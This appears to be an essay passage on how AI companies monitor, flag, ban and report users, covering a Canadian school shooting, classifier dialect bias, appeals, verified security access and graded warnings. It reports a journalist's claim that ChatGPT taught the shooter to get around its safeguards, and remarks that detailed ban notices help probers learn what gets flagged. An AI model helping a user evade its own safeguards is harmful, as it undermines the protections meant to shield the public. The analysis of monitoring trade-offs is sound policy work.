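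The monitor found the account eight months before the attack. A more sensitive classifier would not have helped, because the error, if it was one, lay in the threshold for telling the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, believes a warning could have prevented the shooting. But according to *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the police already knew about the shooter's mental health problems and had once removed guns from her home, which they later returned. A warning from OpenAI might or might not have led them to act differently.

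Suppose a company flags 20,000 accounts a year for violent content, and two of the owners are planning an attack. Reporting all of them would send the police to 19,998 people who are not planning an attack. Suppose staff can narrow the list to the 200 most worrying accounts, including one of the two attackers. Under the cost rule, reporting these makes sense if failing to report the attacker is more than 199 times as bad as a wrong report. Many people would accept that when lives are at stake. But the comparison should count only the harm that a report would prevent. If the police can stop only one such attack in ten, the attack itself has to be about 2,000 times as bad as a wrong report.

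To judge OpenAI's decision fairly, we would need to know how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 and came to nothing. People heard about this one because it ended in a massacre. But employees who had read the account thought it serious enough to report, and their judgment is better evidence than a classifier's score. It is also hard for a company to establish that a threat is "imminent" when it can see only someone's conversations. After a ban it can't see those either, so it may never learn that a vague threat has turned into a plan.

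British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 for failing to warn the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Later that month, a journalist who had obtained some of the conversations said ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. The Canadian government said this raised serious questions (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). If the journalist is right, OpenAI also failed earlier, when its safeguards should have blocked the answers.

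Lowering the threshold for everyone also has dangers. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, told Reuters that AI companies might become a private surveillance arm of the police, and that the loss of privacy would harm marginalised groups most.

### Who gets flagged more

Khoo's concern about police reports is a prediction, but researchers have measured unequal error rates in automated moderation. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that people who labelled tweets for several standard datasets were more likely to mark African American English as toxic. Classifiers trained on those labels learned the same bias and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Labellers who were told a tweet's dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

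Those classifiers were built to detect offensive language and were much simpler than today's, so the result doesn't directly show how often a cyberattack monitor wrongly flags a particular dialect. But any classifier trained on human labels can reproduce the labellers' mistakes, and one trained on artificial examples can wrongly flag harmless text in other dialects if its harmless examples are nearly all in standard English.

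A company can test for this without collecting information about its users' backgrounds. It can have speakers of several dialects write the same harmless requests and compare the flag rates. This takes a lot of requests when the rates are low. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.05% and 0.10% at the 5% significance level, the company needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0005 + 0.0010) ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 47,000

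requests in each dialect. It could start with a smaller test that compares average classifier scores, since a dialect with higher scores will probably get more flags too.

Differences between professions are easier to demonstrate. If errors were independent, someone who asked ten ordinary questions would have a 7% chance of at least one wrong flag at the error rates of Kramár and colleagues' best probe, while someone who asked ten harmless security questions would have a 50% chance. In practice, similar questions tend to get similar scores, so one security researcher may never be wrongly flagged while another is wrongly flagged every day. The second researcher will also appear more suspicious if the monitor counts flags per account.

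Anthropic has also banned working biology researchers without claiming that they meant harm. Some users get banned for where they live instead of what they ask. Sostav reports that Anthropic blocked Russian accounts on a large scale in October 2026. Those blocks are not false positives under Anthropic's rules, but honest users lose access along with dishonest ones.

### Notices and appeals

The easiest remedy is to tell users what has happened. Telling them about a fallback stops them from mistaking it for a decline in quality. A ban notice that names the rule and the date of the activity gives an innocent user something to answer, unlike a label such as "Cyber Abuse". The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give specific reasons when they suspend an account for breaking their terms. It is less clear how much this helps users of chat assistants, since Anthropic's *EU Digital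 Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the law.

Detailed notices also help people who are probing the model by showing them which requests get flagged. A company can limit this by naming the rule and the general activity but not the exact passage or score that triggered the flag. It has less reason to be vague with an organisation whose identity it has already checked.

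Appeals correct some mistakes but need staff. If each of the 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 took ten minutes, reviewing them all would have taken about 66,000 hours, or roughly 70 full-time staff. A company that devotes less staff time to appeals will probably reject more of them without reviewing them properly. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer says that OpenAI refused his appeal and that support staff answered all his later messages by referring him to the first decision.

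Appeals also help less if they take weeks, because a firm like Belo can't work from the first day of a ban. The provider can reduce the damage by letting banned users download their conversations and files while they wait, unless the material is itself dangerous. It could also decide appeals from organisations with many users first, which would reduce the total loss but make individuals, who already have less influence, wait longer.

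### Verified access

Companies increasingly let security professionals verify their identity. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber reduces refusals for verified defenders who analyse malware or reverse-engineer software. Its Daybreak programme gives vetted organisations a specialised model. According to CafeF, the model completed 95% of advanced security requests in OpenAI's own tests, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October 2026.

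If harmful exchanges are rarer among verified users, a company has a good statistical reason to set a higher classifier threshold for them and so flag them less often. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful among ordinary users but only one in 10 million among verified ones. A score that means a 2% chance of harm for an ordinary user then means about a 0.02% chance for a verified user.

Giving verified users a more capable model and less monitoring may attract attackers who steal their accounts, so the company still has to watch those accounts for sudden changes in use. Verification also reduces users' privacy, because they have to hand over proof of identity and perhaps details of their work. It helps employees of known companies more than hobbyists, students and independent researchers. OpenAI says that applying to Daybreak does not guarantee admission. A stricter rule may make matters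 worse for people who are not admitted, and someone who wants to take apart their own television may not see why that should require vetting.

### Graded responses

A company can also start with a mild response and get stricter only if the flags continue. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reports that Anthropic blocked outside tools from using Claude through consumer subscriptions. The programmer David Heinemeier Hansson called the block hostile to customers. Another developer thought it was the gentlest possible response, because users saw a polite message and kept their accounts.

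Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 accounts, of which 20 are harmful. Banning them all immediately would remove 980 harmless users. The company could instead send warnings and ban only the accounts it flags again. If it flags 5% of the harmless accounts and 80% of the harmful ones a second time, it would ban 49 harmless users and 16 harmful ones. This would spare 931 harmless users, but it would miss 4 harmful ones and give the other 16 more time to do damage.

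Warning a user after the first flag and penalizing the account only after a second works well against random errors, but it gives little protection to a security researcher whose normal work keeps triggering the same classifier. A warning also alerts someone who is probing the model, who can then be more careful. If a request could help someone cause mass deaths, a company may reasonably block the answer at once, but it can still wait for a person to review the account's other work before banning it.
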